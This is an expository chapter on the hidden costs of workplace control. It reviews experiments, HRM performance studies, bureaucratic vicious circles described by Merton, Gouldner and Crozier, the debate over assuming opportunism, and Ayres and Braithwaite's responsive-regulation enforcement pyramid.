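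In *Finding the Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider varied whether a restriction applied to both players and whether both had agreed to it. Their 464 subjects played Falk and Kosfeld's game for 20 rounds, with a minimum of only 4 points and a new random partner each round. Before they knew who would be the agent, the two players could agree that the agent would give 40 points, an equal split. This nonbinding agreement was meant to create a norm of generosity, and pairs made one in about 65 to 75 percent of rounds.

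The table shows how gifts changed in these pairs when an agent's partner imposed the minimum (or asked for it, in the version that required consent). The right-hand column comes from a statistical model that compares each person's gifts across rounds.

| How the minimum came about | Change in average gift | Change for the same person |
|---|---|---|
| The principal imposed it on the agent | −5.2 | −2.9 |
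| One player imposed it on the other before they knew their roles | −9.1 | −4.8 |
| One player imposed it on whoever became the agent | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Both players had to agree to it | +2.4 | +3.9 |

Kessler and Leider conclude that control does no harm when it applies to both players, but their evidence is weak. In the right-hand column, the loss of 2.3 points when both players were restricted was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the loss of 2.9 when the principal imposed the minimum on the agent alone. Sharing the restriction may have helped, but the experiment had too little data to show that it eliminated the loss.

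The gain from mutual consent arises partly because refusals lowered the average gift without the restriction to 19.8 points. Agents who wanted a minimum gave less if their partner refused one, perhaps because they suspected that the partner had planned to give nothing as the agent. When neither player asked for a minimum, agents gave 27.0 points, more than the 22.2 they gave when their partner asked for one. Two people who trust each other may therefore do best without any rule, but once one of them has proposed a rule that binds both, refusing it looks suspicious.

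### When one-sided control hurts

Kessler and Leider found that control left the principal worse off only when four conditions held together:

- The agent was under a norm of high effort.
- The principal imposed control on him alone, without his consent.
- The minimum was too low to secure much effort.
- The agent seldom used control himself when he was the principal.

Without the agreement to give 40, most agents gave 4 points or less even when no minimum was imposed. Gifts therefore had little room to fall, and imposing the minimum raised the average gift by about 3.5 points. In additional sessions with a minimum of 10, imposing it lowered gifts only from 29.5 to 28.2 points in pairs that had an agreement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

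The agent's own use of control made a clearer difference. Among people with an agreement, those who imposed the minimum in fewer than two-thirds of their rounds as principal cut their gifts by 4.5 points when someone imposed it on them. The others hardly reacted. Apparently, people who regard a minimum as a sensible precaution when they are in charge don't feel insulted when someone else imposes one. The insurance manager might therefore expect a team leader who checks his own staff to react less badly to being checked than one who leaves them alone.

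A rule that applies to everyone may also seem less insulting than one aimed at one person. Aimone and Butera (2016) tested this in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, using a game with a principal, an agent and an investor. The principal could limit how far the agent repaid the investor's kindness. Unlike in Falk and Kosfeld's game, the principal and the agent had the same financial interests, but control still had hidden costs.

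The hidden costs of control were smaller when the principal set a rule in advance for all agents than when she restricted one person directly. Yet principals used restrictions less often when the restrictions had to apply to everyone, perhaps because they hesitated to limit people they had no reason to distrust. This difference in hidden costs fits Schnedler and Vadovic's findings better than it fits Sliwka's conformist model, in which a general rule can suggest that most people are selfish.

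### People who don't care whether a rule is fair

Legitimacy gives someone a reason to obey only if he cares about doing what he should. It can keep a willing clerk from turning against a rule, but it won't stop a committed opportunist from breaking it when nobody is looking. In Greenberg's study, theft rose even at the plant that received the thorough explanation, and Nagin and Telep's doubts about robbery apply to anyone who breaks a rule he knows is right.

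Kessler and Leider's experiment gives some idea of how common such people are. When a pair had agreed on a gift of 40 points and the principal then left the agent free, 56 percent of agents gave exactly 40, but 26 percent gave 4 points or less. A minimum of 10 would have secured at least 10 points from each of these low givers, whether or not they thought the minimum was fair.

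## Management by control and management by commitment

A company's rules are only one part of how it manages its staff. A clerk who has to do five in-depth checks a week also has a job description, a pay scheme and some idea of how readily the company would dismiss him, and any of these may affect how he responds to the rule. Management researchers therefore often compare whole systems of management practices. *From Control to Commitment in the Workplace* (Walton, 1985) drew the best-known distinction, between a strategy of imposing control and one of eliciting commitment.

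Under Walton's control strategy, managers divide work into small, fixed jobs, set a minimum standard for each, pay a set rate for a measured day's work and employ layers of supervisors to check that people meet the standard. Under the commitment strategy, teams do broad jobs that include planning and improving the work. The company trains them, consults them, gives them some job security and often shares its gains with them. Walton's control strategy therefore includes more than restrictions, monitoring and penalties.

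Walton compares two plants in the chemical products division of one American corporation that had similar products and technology. In the first, teams of 10 to 15 people supervised themselves, earned more as they mastered more skills, and knew the plant's costs and market share. This plant was one of the division's best performers. In the second, workers had fixed jobs with minimum standards, and they pressed newcomers not to exceed those standards. Managers were busy documenting an "airtight case" against people with poor attendance or output, and workers responded with grievances, walkouts and sabotage.

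At the second plant, the minimum required of workers seems to have become the most they would do, much as with Falk and Kosfeld's weak minimum but on a larger scale. But Walton chose the two plants to illustrate an argument, and the first was new while the second was old. Managers may also have become strict because the workers were already hostile.

Expectations remain high under the commitment strategy, and Walton's teams had targets well above any minimum. He warns that if real commitment is missing, policies designed for committed workers can leave a company worse off than the old controls would.

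### Why single changes may do little

Two changes can each lose money alone but make money together, so a manager who tried them one at a time would abandon both. Suppose the insurance company trains its clerks to settle unusual claims, at a cost of 20 euros a week each, but still makes them pass every such claim to a supervisor. It loses the 20 euros because nobody uses the training. If it instead lets untrained clerks settle the claims, it saves 100 euros of supervisors' time, but mistakes cost 130, so it loses 30. If it does both, and training prevents the mistakes, it gains 80.

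Job security may matter for a similar reason. A clerk who sees how the office could manage with fewer people has good reason to keep quiet if he might lose his job as a result. Walton saw many companies try fashionable techniques one by one, such as quality circles (small groups of workers who meet to solve production problems). He thought the benefits soon faded unless the companies also changed their other management practices.

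The best early evidence for this idea comes from the steel industry. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, visited 26 plants that used the same production process and collected productivity data over time. Plants that adopted groups of practices together, such as teams, training, job security and incentive pay, became considerably more productive, while changes in single practices had little or no effect. One weakness is that managers had to recall which practices had been in place and when.

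### Steel minimills and a survey of 968 firms

Arthur (1994), in *Effects of Human Resource Systems on Manufacturing Performance and Turnover*, applied the distinction between control and commitment to American minimills, which make steel from scrap metal. Among 30 mills, those with commitment systems needed fewer hours of labour per ton of steel, wasted less material and lost fewer staff. However, Arthur had found earlier that mills competing mainly on distinctive products rather than price tended to favour commitment, so the two groups may have differed in more than how they managed people.

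Huselid (1995), in *The Impact of Human Resource Management Practices on Turnover*, studied a much wider range of companies. He sent a questionnaire to the senior personnel manager at each of 3,452 listed American firms, and 968 (28 percent) gave usable answers about 13 "high-performance" practices. He sorted the practices into two groups. One covered skills and participation, such as training, attitude surveys, grievance procedures and profit-sharing. The other covered formal appraisals, merit-based pay and promotion, and the number of applicants per job.

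The table shows the estimated difference when a firm scores one standard deviation higher on both groups.

| Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Staff leaving each year | 1.3 percentage points lower (average 18.4%) |
| Annual sales per employee | $27,044 higher (average $171,099) |
| Market value per employee | $18,641 higher |
| Annual cash flow per employee | $3,814 higher |

These differences are large, but they don't show that trusting people works better than checking on them. Huselid's index of high-performance practices includes appraisals, which are a form of monitoring. When he analyzed both groups of practices together, only the group with appraisals and merit pay clearly predicted sales per employee, while the group covering skills and participation better predicted cash flow. He also found only modest evidence that the practices strengthened one another, although he considered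 his measures of this exploratory.

Later studies also link the practices to better results. A 2006 meta-analysis of 92 studies by Combs and colleagues found an average correlation with performance of 0.20, so the practices account for about 4 percent of the differences in performance between firms. *Do performance measures matter* (2019) covered 192 studies of 47,741 firms and workplaces and found a stronger link with operational results, such as productivity, than with financial ones.

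### Whether the practices or the profits come first

A profitable company can afford more training, and a company in trouble often cuts it. Good leaders may also treat their staff well and make sound commercial decisions, without the first causing the second. The survey answers may also be unreliable. Wright, Gardner and colleagues (2004), in *The Relationship Between HR Practices and Firm Performance*, describe an experiment in which executives and students read about fictitious companies. Information about a company's past performance influenced which personnel practices they said it had.

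Wright and colleagues studied 45 units of a North American food-service company. The units sold similar products and were similar in size, but could largely manage their staff as they liked. An average of 113 salespeople, warehouse workers and drivers per unit answered the survey, so the study did not rely on one manager's account of each unit's practices. This matters because a single employee's account turned out to be a very poor guide to what the rest of the unit reported.

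The practices correlated about as strongly with a unit's past performance as with its later performance. Once the researchers controlled for past performance, the correlation with later performance almost disappeared.

This result counts against taking the usual correlations at face value, but it doesn't show that the practices are useless. Let a be the correlation between practices and past performance, b the correlation between practices and later performance, and s the correlation between past and later performance. The link that remains after controlling for the past is:

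(b − as) / √((1 − a²)(1 − s²))

If a and b are both 0.4 and s is 0.9, the correlation is only 0.10. We would see the same pattern if good practices had raised performance years earlier and little had changed since. With 62 observations, Wright and colleagues could not have distinguished a correlation of 0.10 from zero.

Larger studies leave the question open too. Wright and colleagues describe a study by Guest and others of 366 British companies, in which the practices predicted later profits until the researchers controlled for earlier profits. They also cite a consulting firm's study of 51 corporations, which suggests that the practices do affect performance. Practices in 1999 correlated at 0.41 with financial performance in 2001, while performance in 1999 correlated at only 0.19 with practices in 2001. With so few companies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

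Saridakis, Lai and Cooper (2016), in *Exploring the relationship between HRM and firm performance*, pooled eight studies that measured practices first and performance later, covering 1,661 organisations. They report a correlation of 0.29 after correcting for measurement error, or 0.22 before the correction, and conclude that systems of practices work better than single ones. But both results depend heavily on one study of 275 small firms, which found a correlation of 0.69. None of the other seven found more than 0.27. Leaving that study out changes the uncorrected averages as follows:

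| | All eight studies | Without the study of 275 firms |
|---|---|---|
| All practices | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Systems of practices | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Single practices | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The advantage of whole systems disappears, so the evidence for combining practices comes more from the steel plants than from this meta-analysis. Measuring performance later also doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a firm that was profitable before adopting the practices will often be profitable afterwards.

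Ogbonnaya, Daniels and colleagues, in *A theory-based analysis of null causality between HRM practices and outcomes*, followed 160 English hospital and health-service trusts through four surveys between 2008 and 2014. They combined training, appraisal, participation and autonomy into one measure. Trusts that scored higher on it later had more satisfied staff, but their patients did not become more satisfied. Nor did patient satisfaction predict later changes in the measure. The researchers suggest that a stable organisation settles into a balance in which neither these practices nor patient satisfaction changes much. If so, researchers would learn more by studying organisations that suddenly change how they manage people.

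When Ogbonnaya and colleagues examined the practices separately, they found some signs of reverse causation. Job satisfaction predicted later training and autonomy in some years, and patient satisfaction in 2012 predicted autonomy in 2014. In the other direction, appraisal predicted later job satisfaction about as well as participation and autonomy did. People don't necessarily resent having their work assessed, although expecting an evaluation made a task less interesting in some of the laboratory experiments.

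### More measurement in Indian textile mills

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues created such a sudden change in a randomised trial, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They worked with large family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, many of which kept few usable records of faulty cloth, broken machines or stock. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all 20 plants. At 14 plants chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help managers adopt 38 practices. The other six received only the diagnosis.

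Many of the practices involved closer measurement. Staff recorded defects and machine stoppages every day, and managers met to review the figures. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, as the mills produced better cloth, ran more efficiently and held less stock.

The trial is much better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, though it covered few firms and can't separate the effect of measurement from the effects of the other changes, which included rewards for good performance. Its results are compatible with the experiments on hidden costs. A manager can use a record of which loom keeps breaking to decide what to repair, without suggesting that she distrusts the person who runs it. The mills started with so little information that better records could help even if nobody worked harder.

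More measurement also led to more delegation. The owners had kept many decisions within the family, partly because they feared theft. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report that better information allowed owners to leave more decisions to their plant managers. Delegating to managers is different from giving freedom to the workers at the looms, but it shows that monitoring can replace restrictions as well as add to them.

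The food-service company in Wright and colleagues' study worked similarly. Headquarters tracked each unit's productivity, quality, losses and profits but left most decisions about staff to the unit, under a principle it called "earned autonomy". Walton's self-supervising teams also knew far more about their plant's costs than workers in narrow jobs usually do. A firm can therefore collect a lot of information about the work and still leave people wide discretion, or collect very little and allow almost none, so "control" and "commitment" are not two ends of a single scale.

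### Enabling and coercive rules

Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996) that written rules and procedures, however extensive, can also be either enabling or coercive. An enabling rule helps people do their work well and deal with problems, while a coercive rule is meant to force effort out of people who might not give it.

Adler and Borys distinguish enabling procedures from coercive ones by their design. Under an enabling procedure, people can correct what doesn't work, understand the reasons for the procedure, see how their own task fits into the whole, and depart from the procedure when the situation requires. A coercive procedure treats any departure as suspect and gives people only the information they need to comply.

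Adler had studied an enabling version of a very strict system at NUMMI, a car plant in California that General Motors and Toyota ran together. Every job had a standard method that specified individual movements, but the assembly workers timed one another and wrote the methods themselves. They had little freedom from minute to minute but a good deal of influence over the standards.

Walton's second chemical plant is an example of coercive management. Its engineers were under pressure to raise output, and workers expected any change in methods to become an excuse for demanding more. Even the supervisors helped obstruct the engineers. The company had trouble introducing better methods because nobody on the shop floor expected to benefit from them.

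The insurance manager could make her five checks a week enabling by showing the clerk which kinds of claim most often turn out to be forged and letting him choose his five on that basis. But if she began to use the number of errors he reported to decide whom to dismiss, he would have a reason to stop reporting them, and she would lose the information that made the checks useful.

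## Why controls multiply in bureaucracies

When a clerk stops reporting his errors, his manager learns of them from angry claimants. She may respond by requiring a second signature on every file. The clerk then checks each file less carefully because a colleague will review it, and the colleague hurries because the clerk has already checked it. More errors get through, and the manager concludes that she needs more controls.

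In the 1940s and 1950s, American sociologists described several loops in which control produces the conduct that seems to justify more control. James March and Herbert Simon drew three of them as diagrams in their 1958 book *Organizations*. In each diagram, managers who want control choose a method that partly works, and its side effects then persuade them to use more of it. The French sociologist Michel Crozier called these loops vicious circles in "The Bureaucratic System of Organization", a chapter of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*.

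### Rigid rules, divided departments and minimum effort

In Robert Merton's 1940 account, managers want their staff to behave predictably, so they write standard procedures and check that people follow them. The staff gradually come to treat the procedure as the purpose of the job, which Merton called the displacement of goals. Suppose an insurance company requires original receipts, and a claimant's receipts burned along with her house. A clerk who thinks only of the procedure rejects the claim. When she complains, his safest defence is to point to the rule, so he follows it more closely next time. His superiors take the complaint as a sign that the office needs more regulation.

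Crozier thought the obvious questions about this account were why managers keep using a method that works badly and why the organisation doesn't get steadily worse. March and Simon's diagram contains a partial answer to the first. Rigid behaviour is at least predictable, so managers get what they originally wanted, while much of the harm falls on clients.

Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and promoted development, describes a loop that begins with delegation. Managers who can't decide everything hand decisions to specialised departments. The specialists get better at their work, but they also start to care more about their department's aims than the organisation's. Departments then compete, their decisions reflect the competition, and the organisation misses its goals. Managers conclude that the problems need more expert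 attention and delegate again. So although delegation is almost the opposite of restriction, managers can't be sure it will free them from these loops.

Alvin Gouldner's 1954 version is the closest to the experiments on minimum requirements. Impersonal rules make authority easier to bear, since a foreman can say that the company requires something instead of giving a personal order. But workers also learn from the rules how little they can do without being punished, and those who feel no attachment to the company's goals do only that much. Managers see poor effort and supervise more closely. This reminds everybody who is in charge and brings back the tension that the rules had eased, and managers then turn to rules again.

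### The gypsum plant

Gouldner based his account on a gypsum mine and factory that he studied between 1948 and 1951 and called Oscar Center. Burawoy (1982) recounts in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* that a manager known as Old Doug had run the plant leniently. He had few rules and rarely enforced them, and in return workers cooperated and were loyal. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern.

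Old Doug died in 1948. His successor, Peel, brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. He made it harder for workers to change jobs within the plant, stopped them from doing private jobs on company time, and no longer let injured workers recover in the sample room, where the work was light. Motivation fell, and after another change of manager, the workers went on a wildcat strike, without their union's approval. They complained about broken promises, the speed of new machines, and foremen who joined in the production work, which the workers experienced as close supervision.

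Management could have tried to restore morale instead, for example by letting workers help decide how fast the machines ran. Gouldner thought managers avoided this because they wanted remedies they could control alone.

Burawoy doubts that Peel's arrival explains the change. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the indulgency pattern. The company had begun installing $1.5 million worth of machinery shortly before Old Doug died. It also faced stronger competition after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Old Doug might have tightened discipline too if he had lived. If Burawoy is right, the new machines and the market could have caused both the extra rules and much of the workers' anger, so the loop between rules and anger would explain less than Gouldner thought.

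### Crozier's two French organisations

Crozier studied a large government office in Paris (the "Clerical Agency") and a state-owned tobacco manufacturer (the "Industrial Monopoly"). The workers he described were less passive than those Merton described. They used the rules to protect themselves, and some of them gained from the organisation's failures. Crozier found a loop with four parts.

The growth of controls began with impersonal rules. In the Clerical Agency, rules prescribed each routine operation and the order of its steps. Competitive examinations determined who moved up to a higher category, and seniority determined almost everything else. Supervisors therefore had little power to reward good workers or punish bad ones. In this respect, workers were almost as independent as the self-employed.

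No set of rules covers every case, so someone still had to make the remaining decisions. A local supervisor could have played favourites, which the rules were meant to prevent. The decisions therefore moved up to people who were out of reach of those affected and so didn't know the facts. In the Industrial Monopoly, the director and assistant director had to settle every shop-floor problem.

Once superiors had few favours to give and subordinates had little to bargain with, the ranks had little reason to deal with each other. Each rank became isolated, and its members came under pressure from their peers instead of their superiors. Workers in the Monopoly sometimes disagreed privately with their group but repeated its official line in public. A group could also defend its routines as if they were the purpose of the whole organisation, since outsiders had little influence over it.

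Finally, anyone who controlled what the rules left uncertain became powerful. In the Monopoly, the main uncertainty was machine breakdowns. Only maintenance workers could repair the machines, and nobody could write a rule for when a machine would fail or how long the repair should take. Production workers and their supervisors depended on the maintenance workers, who had no formal authority over them. The more completely the rules covered everything else, the more power this dependence gave the maintenance workers.

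Other employees resented such privileges and feared depending on the people who held them. The only remedy they trusted was more impersonal rules and decisions made still higher up, which started the cycle again. Poor results also led to more rules and centralisation, because senior officials had no other tools and the people below them, protected by rigidity, didn't ask for more discretion. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from" its errors.

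This loop doesn't require anyone to feel insulted or lose interest in the work. It could operate among people who were selfish from the start, so a manager can't rule it out by showing that her staff don't mind being controlled.

Crozier admitted his data were specifically French, and he thought a cultural fear of face-to-face authority helped keep the circle going. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, he chose France partly because he believed its organisations came close to the ideal bureaucracy described by the sociologist Max Weber. Those organisations are good places to see how the circle works, but studying them can't establish how common it is.

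### What a supervisor cannot learn by watching

Monitoring can lead a supervisor to distrust workers and keep monitoring them, even if they don't react to being watched. In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had students supervise two workers and check one much more often than the other. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors could later choose whom to check, they tended to keep checking the one they had watched more closely, and they trusted him less. They thought he had worked because they were watching, and that the other had worked because he wanted to.

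Their reasoning was partly sound. Suppose the insurance manager thinks that a new clerk is equally likely to be conscientious or an opportunist. A conscientious clerk always works well, while an opportunist does so with probability q. After n good weeks, she should believe that he is conscientious with probability:

1 / (1 + qⁿ)

A supervisor starts out 50 percent confident that each of two clerks is trustworthy. If an opportunist works well in only 30 percent of unwatched weeks, two good weeks from the clerk she leaves unwatched raise her confidence in him to 92 percent. If an opportunist always works well when watched, her confidence in the clerk she watches stays at 50 percent, however many good weeks she sees. She trusts him less than his colleague only because he has had no chance to prove himself.

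Control therefore hides the evidence that would show whether she needs it. Falk and Kosfeld's pessimistic principals had the same problem.

A trial without supervision would give the manager the evidence she lacks about the clerk, but it can look too expensive. Suppose supervision costs her 10 euros a week, an unwatched opportunist costs her 50, and she is 70 percent sure that the clerk is conscientious. Leaving him alone for a week costs her 15 euros on average, so each week it looks cheaper to supervise him. Yet if one unwatched week would show whether he is conscientious, the trial costs only 5 euros more than supervision. It then saves her an average of 7 euros a week for as long as he stays, because there is a 70 percent chance that she can stop supervising him. She still may not try it if her own boss would blame her for a theft but would never notice the wasted supervision.

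David Packard, co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, recalled that workers did react to controls at General Electric, where he worked in the late 1930s. The company closely guarded its tool and parts bins to prevent theft. In his account, many employees set out to prove the distrust justified by taking tools and parts whenever they could. He later insisted that Hewlett-Packard keep its own bins open. In this story, guarding the bins provoked theft, and each theft would have confirmed General Electric's reasons for guarding them. But this is one man's memory, and he had co-founded a company that was proud of trusting people. He also couldn't know how much the employees would have stolen from open bins.

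### Whether managers should expect opportunism

Transaction cost economics is a theory of why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest on the market. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) says that it treats people as opportunistic, which he defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". This includes lying and cheating, which goes beyond doing only what an employer can enforce. In his theory, one advantage of a firm is that managers can monitor people and give orders in ways that a customer can't.

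In 1996 the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran called transaction cost theory "bad for practice". They distinguished opportunistic behaviour from the attitude behind it. Surveillance and sanctions can suppress the behaviour, but people who feel distrusted may become more willing to cheat, and will do so wherever the controls don't reach. When managers discover the cheating, they add more controls. Managers who learn from the theory to expect opportunism could therefore end up causing it. Ghoshal and Moran also argued that firms are more than substitutes for failed markets, because people in them can come to share a purpose.

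Williamson replied in the same year that he had assumed only that some people cheat and that they are hard to identify in advance. He also expected people to look ahead. If heavy control has bad side effects, managers who know about them can allow for them when deciding how much to use.

That answer works in theory, because nothing in the theory requires a manager to ignore the hidden cost of control. But she can allow for the side effects only if she knows about them. Strickland's supervisors had no evidence of them, and in Crozier's organisations the evidence rarely reached anyone who could act on it. The foresight Williamson describes seems most realistic where a firm can compare branches that use different amounts of control.

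Geoffrey Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists but argues that people also fail to keep contracts for other reasons. Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, put more weight on the limits of people's reasoning and on how they frame a situation. A manager who treats a misunderstanding as cheating will tighten control over someone who only needed a clearer instruction. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, find many criticisms of Williamson's assumption of opportunism credible, but say the critics have made little progress on an alternative.

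### Evidence beyond the case studies

Experiments support separate parts of the loop. Some people give less under a weak minimum, and Strickland's supervisors kept watching the worker they had watched before. These results don't establish how often the whole loop occurs in real organisations. A direct test would tighten the rules in some randomly chosen branches of a company, then leave all the managers free to add rules and count how many each branch added over the next few years.

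A growing number of rules does not by itself prove the loop. Tannenbaum (1962) calls control "an inevitable correlate of organization", and a company that hires another thousand people will need more coordination even if they all behave perfectly. In *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, Perrow (1973) says the early management advice to keep records, write down policies and specialise was simple-minded but worked, because firms were growing and had few models to follow.

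In a 1998 study of an American university's written rules, Martin Schulz found that the university created new rules more slowly as existing ones accumulated, perhaps because fewer problems remained for new rules to address. This is evidence against the idea that rules generate more rules without limit. Schulz counted rules but did not measure how strictly they were enforced, so supervision could have kept growing even as rule-making slowed.

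### What stops the loop

A feedback loop can settle down by itself. Suppose an office would have M incidents of misconduct a year with no rules, its managers keep r rules for each incident in the previous year, and each rule provokes v more incidents than it prevents. If rv is less than 1, the number of rules settles at:

rM / (1 − rv)

If an office has 8 incidents, managers set one rule for every two incidents, and each rule provokes one extra incident, the managers start with 4 rules. The number then rises to 6, 7 and 7.5 and levels off at 8, leaving the office with twice as many rules and incidents as it started with. The rules would multiply without end only if each one provoked at least two extra incidents. The effect may also weaken once people have no voluntary effort left to withdraw. If a rule prevents more misconduct than it provokes, the office settles with fewer rules than it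 began with.

Selznick saw the Tennessee Valley Authority limit the damage in two ways. It gave its opponents seats on its policymaking bodies, and it spread a shared ideology that kept people at every level reasonably loyal. Workers can also refuse a rule. Oscar Center's miners successfully resisted a ban on absenteeism, helped by their solidarity and a widespread feeling that dangerous work entitled them to some freedom. Burawoy points out that armies supervise soldiers closely despite the danger, and that South African mines relied on brutal coercion, so danger alone doesn't protect people from control.

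In Crozier's account, the loop runs only until the organisation's failures become too serious to ignore. A crisis follows, in which individuals take the initiative and personal authority overrides the rules for a while. Reform then comes from the top and applies everywhere, including places that had no problem. It often sweeps away local privileges and leaves the organisation more centralised than before. Organisations that never adjust may close. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argues that organisations change too little and in inappropriate ways, and that nearly all of them disappear. Old bureaucracies may therefore seem stable partly because we see only the survivors. A government office can also survive failures that would bankrupt an insurance company.

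Many employees also have good reasons to keep the system as it is. Crozier came to see bureaucratic structures as a necessary protection against the risks of acting together. Seniority rules protect a clerk from a manager who dislikes him, and a detailed procedure protects him from blame when something goes wrong. He may therefore complain about the rules and still oppose removing them.

Even a very rigid organisation depends on some voluntary effort. French public employees have repeatedly held a *grève du zèle*, in which they bring work almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter. The tactic works only because they normally do a good deal that no rule requires and ignore some rules that would get in the way.

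## Escalating enforcement in regulation and taxation

In the bureaucracies that Crozier described, controls piled up because nobody had a good reason to remove them. A regulator can try to avoid this by deciding in advance when it will tighten control and when it will relax it again. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes the best-known design of this kind. An inspector first tries to persuade a firm to fix a problem, becomes stricter each time the firm refuses, and returns to persuasion once the firm complies.

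### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the inspector's options as a pyramid. For workplace safety or nursing homes, the steps from the bottom up might be:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The pyramid is wide at the bottom because inspectors should settle most cases there. In this theory, persuasion works so often partly because firms know about the severe sanctions at the top, even if inspectors never mention them.

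Intermediate sanctions matter too. A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a station off the air will hardly ever use it, because it would be far too harsh for most offences. The station knows this and can ignore the threat. A regulator's threats are more believable if it can respond to each refusal to comply with a slightly harsher penalty. This also makes stalling less profitable, since a firm can no longer postpone an expensive repair without penalty by negotiating about it.

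Inspectors don't need to know in advance why a particular firm complies. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are one official's impression, but they illustrate how the 75 percent could stop complying if there were no credible threat, and how a regulator that treated every firm like the 5 percent could antagonise those willing to comply.

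### Persuasion and punishment as a repeated game

In 1984, John Scholz modelled enforcement as a game in which a firm can cooperate or evade, and an inspector can be flexible or insist on every rule. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his example of sulphur pollution. Each cell of the payoff table shows how much sulphur the firm removes and the firm's costs, including any penalties.

| | Flexible inspector | Strict inspector |
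|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the inspector gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, whatever the other does. They therefore end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million.

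The result can change if they keep meeting and the inspector plays tit-for-tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the firm's previous move. Let δ be the weight that the firm gives to the next round, which is lower if there may not be one. A firm that evades once saves $1 million now. If it then returns to cooperation, it pays $2 million extra in the next round, because the inspector is strict. Evading doesn't pay if:

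2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ ½

A firm that planned to evade forever would face the same threshold. An inspector who will probably return can therefore risk starting with trust, unlike a customs officer dealing with a foreign trader he will never see again.

Regular contact also gives inspectors and firms time to learn whether they can trust each other with a bribe. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose that an outside group, such as a trade union in a safety case, should have access to the inspector's information, take part in the negotiations and have the right to prosecute.

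The game also assumes that each side sees correctly what the other has done. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, and the inspector once mistakes a cooperative firm for an evader. He is strict in the next round, the firm retaliates by evading in the round after that, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. On average, the firm now pays $2.5 million and removes only 87.5 tons a round. Both remain worse off until one of them chooses not to retaliate.

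Inspectors can also identify a breach correctly but misread the motive. An OECD report lists failure to understand the law, loss of belief in it, unfair procedures, the cost of complying and weak deterrence as separate causes of non-compliance. A heavier fine is an obvious remedy only for weak deterrence.

### What happened in nursing homes and elsewhere

Much of the evidence for the pyramid comes from Braithwaite's research in Australian and American nursing homes, where he and his colleagues watched inspections and interviewed managers. Even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, for-profit homes often agreed to expensive improvements. Managers said that the law required the improvements or that residents would benefit. One administrator complained that the nurses from another agency "always assume the worst".

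Friendly inspectors also learned more. On nearly every visit, a staff member gave them a useful tip, which they could use to punish a home that refused to improve. Trust therefore helped them detect offences, so treating trust and deterrence as alternatives overlooks part of its value.

The fieldwork shows that managers have mixed motives, but it doesn't measure whether homes improved more under a pyramid than under constant punishment. A study of 96 Australian regulators also couldn't show which agencies achieved their goals. It found a group of agencies with enormous powers they almost never used, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns". Firms may have cooperated because they feared those powers, but an agency may also be gentle because it has grown too close to the industry.

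Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, say that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. They distinguish a "tit for tat" version from a "restorative justice" version. An inspector who matched each offence with a penalty would be following tit for tat, but might do nothing to repair the relationship or the harm.

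Parker and Nielsen also studied what businesses thought of Australia's competition regulator. Opinion was sharply divided over its former chair, Allan Fels, who had used the media aggressively against companies that broke the law. *The Fels Effect* argues that people judged him by one of two opposed theories, one based on conflict and deterrence and the other on cooperation. A responsive regulator would use both deterrence and cooperation, so neither theory is a good standard for judging one.

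*Responsive competition law* (Sauter, 2025) finds that EU competition enforcement already follows a pyramid, because the authorities take companies' reactions into account when choosing a legal instrument. This shows that a large regulator can work this way, but not that companies comply more as a result.

### When persuasion comes too late

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* summarizes this model as always starting enforcement at the bottom of the pyramid. That is sensible for a missing form but not for a leaking chemical tank. Suppose persuasion works 90 percent of the time, a failure causes $1 million of damage before the next visit, and closing the plant at once costs $50,000. Starting with persuasion then costs $100,000 on average, twice as much as closing the plant. An inspector should skip the lower steps whenever the chance of failure multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost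 of acting immediately.

Ayres and Braithwaite partly accept this. They concede that the state may have to punish the most serious offences automatically when it deals with an offender only once. Regulators also told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented interference so much that they let their homes go out of business. Fines don't deter such owners, so the pyramid needs sanctions that stop them from operating.

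Some regulators have reversed the order. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first, learned from this how willing firms were to comply, and then became more flexible. The approach seems most useful when a rule is new and nobody knows yet how firms will respond.

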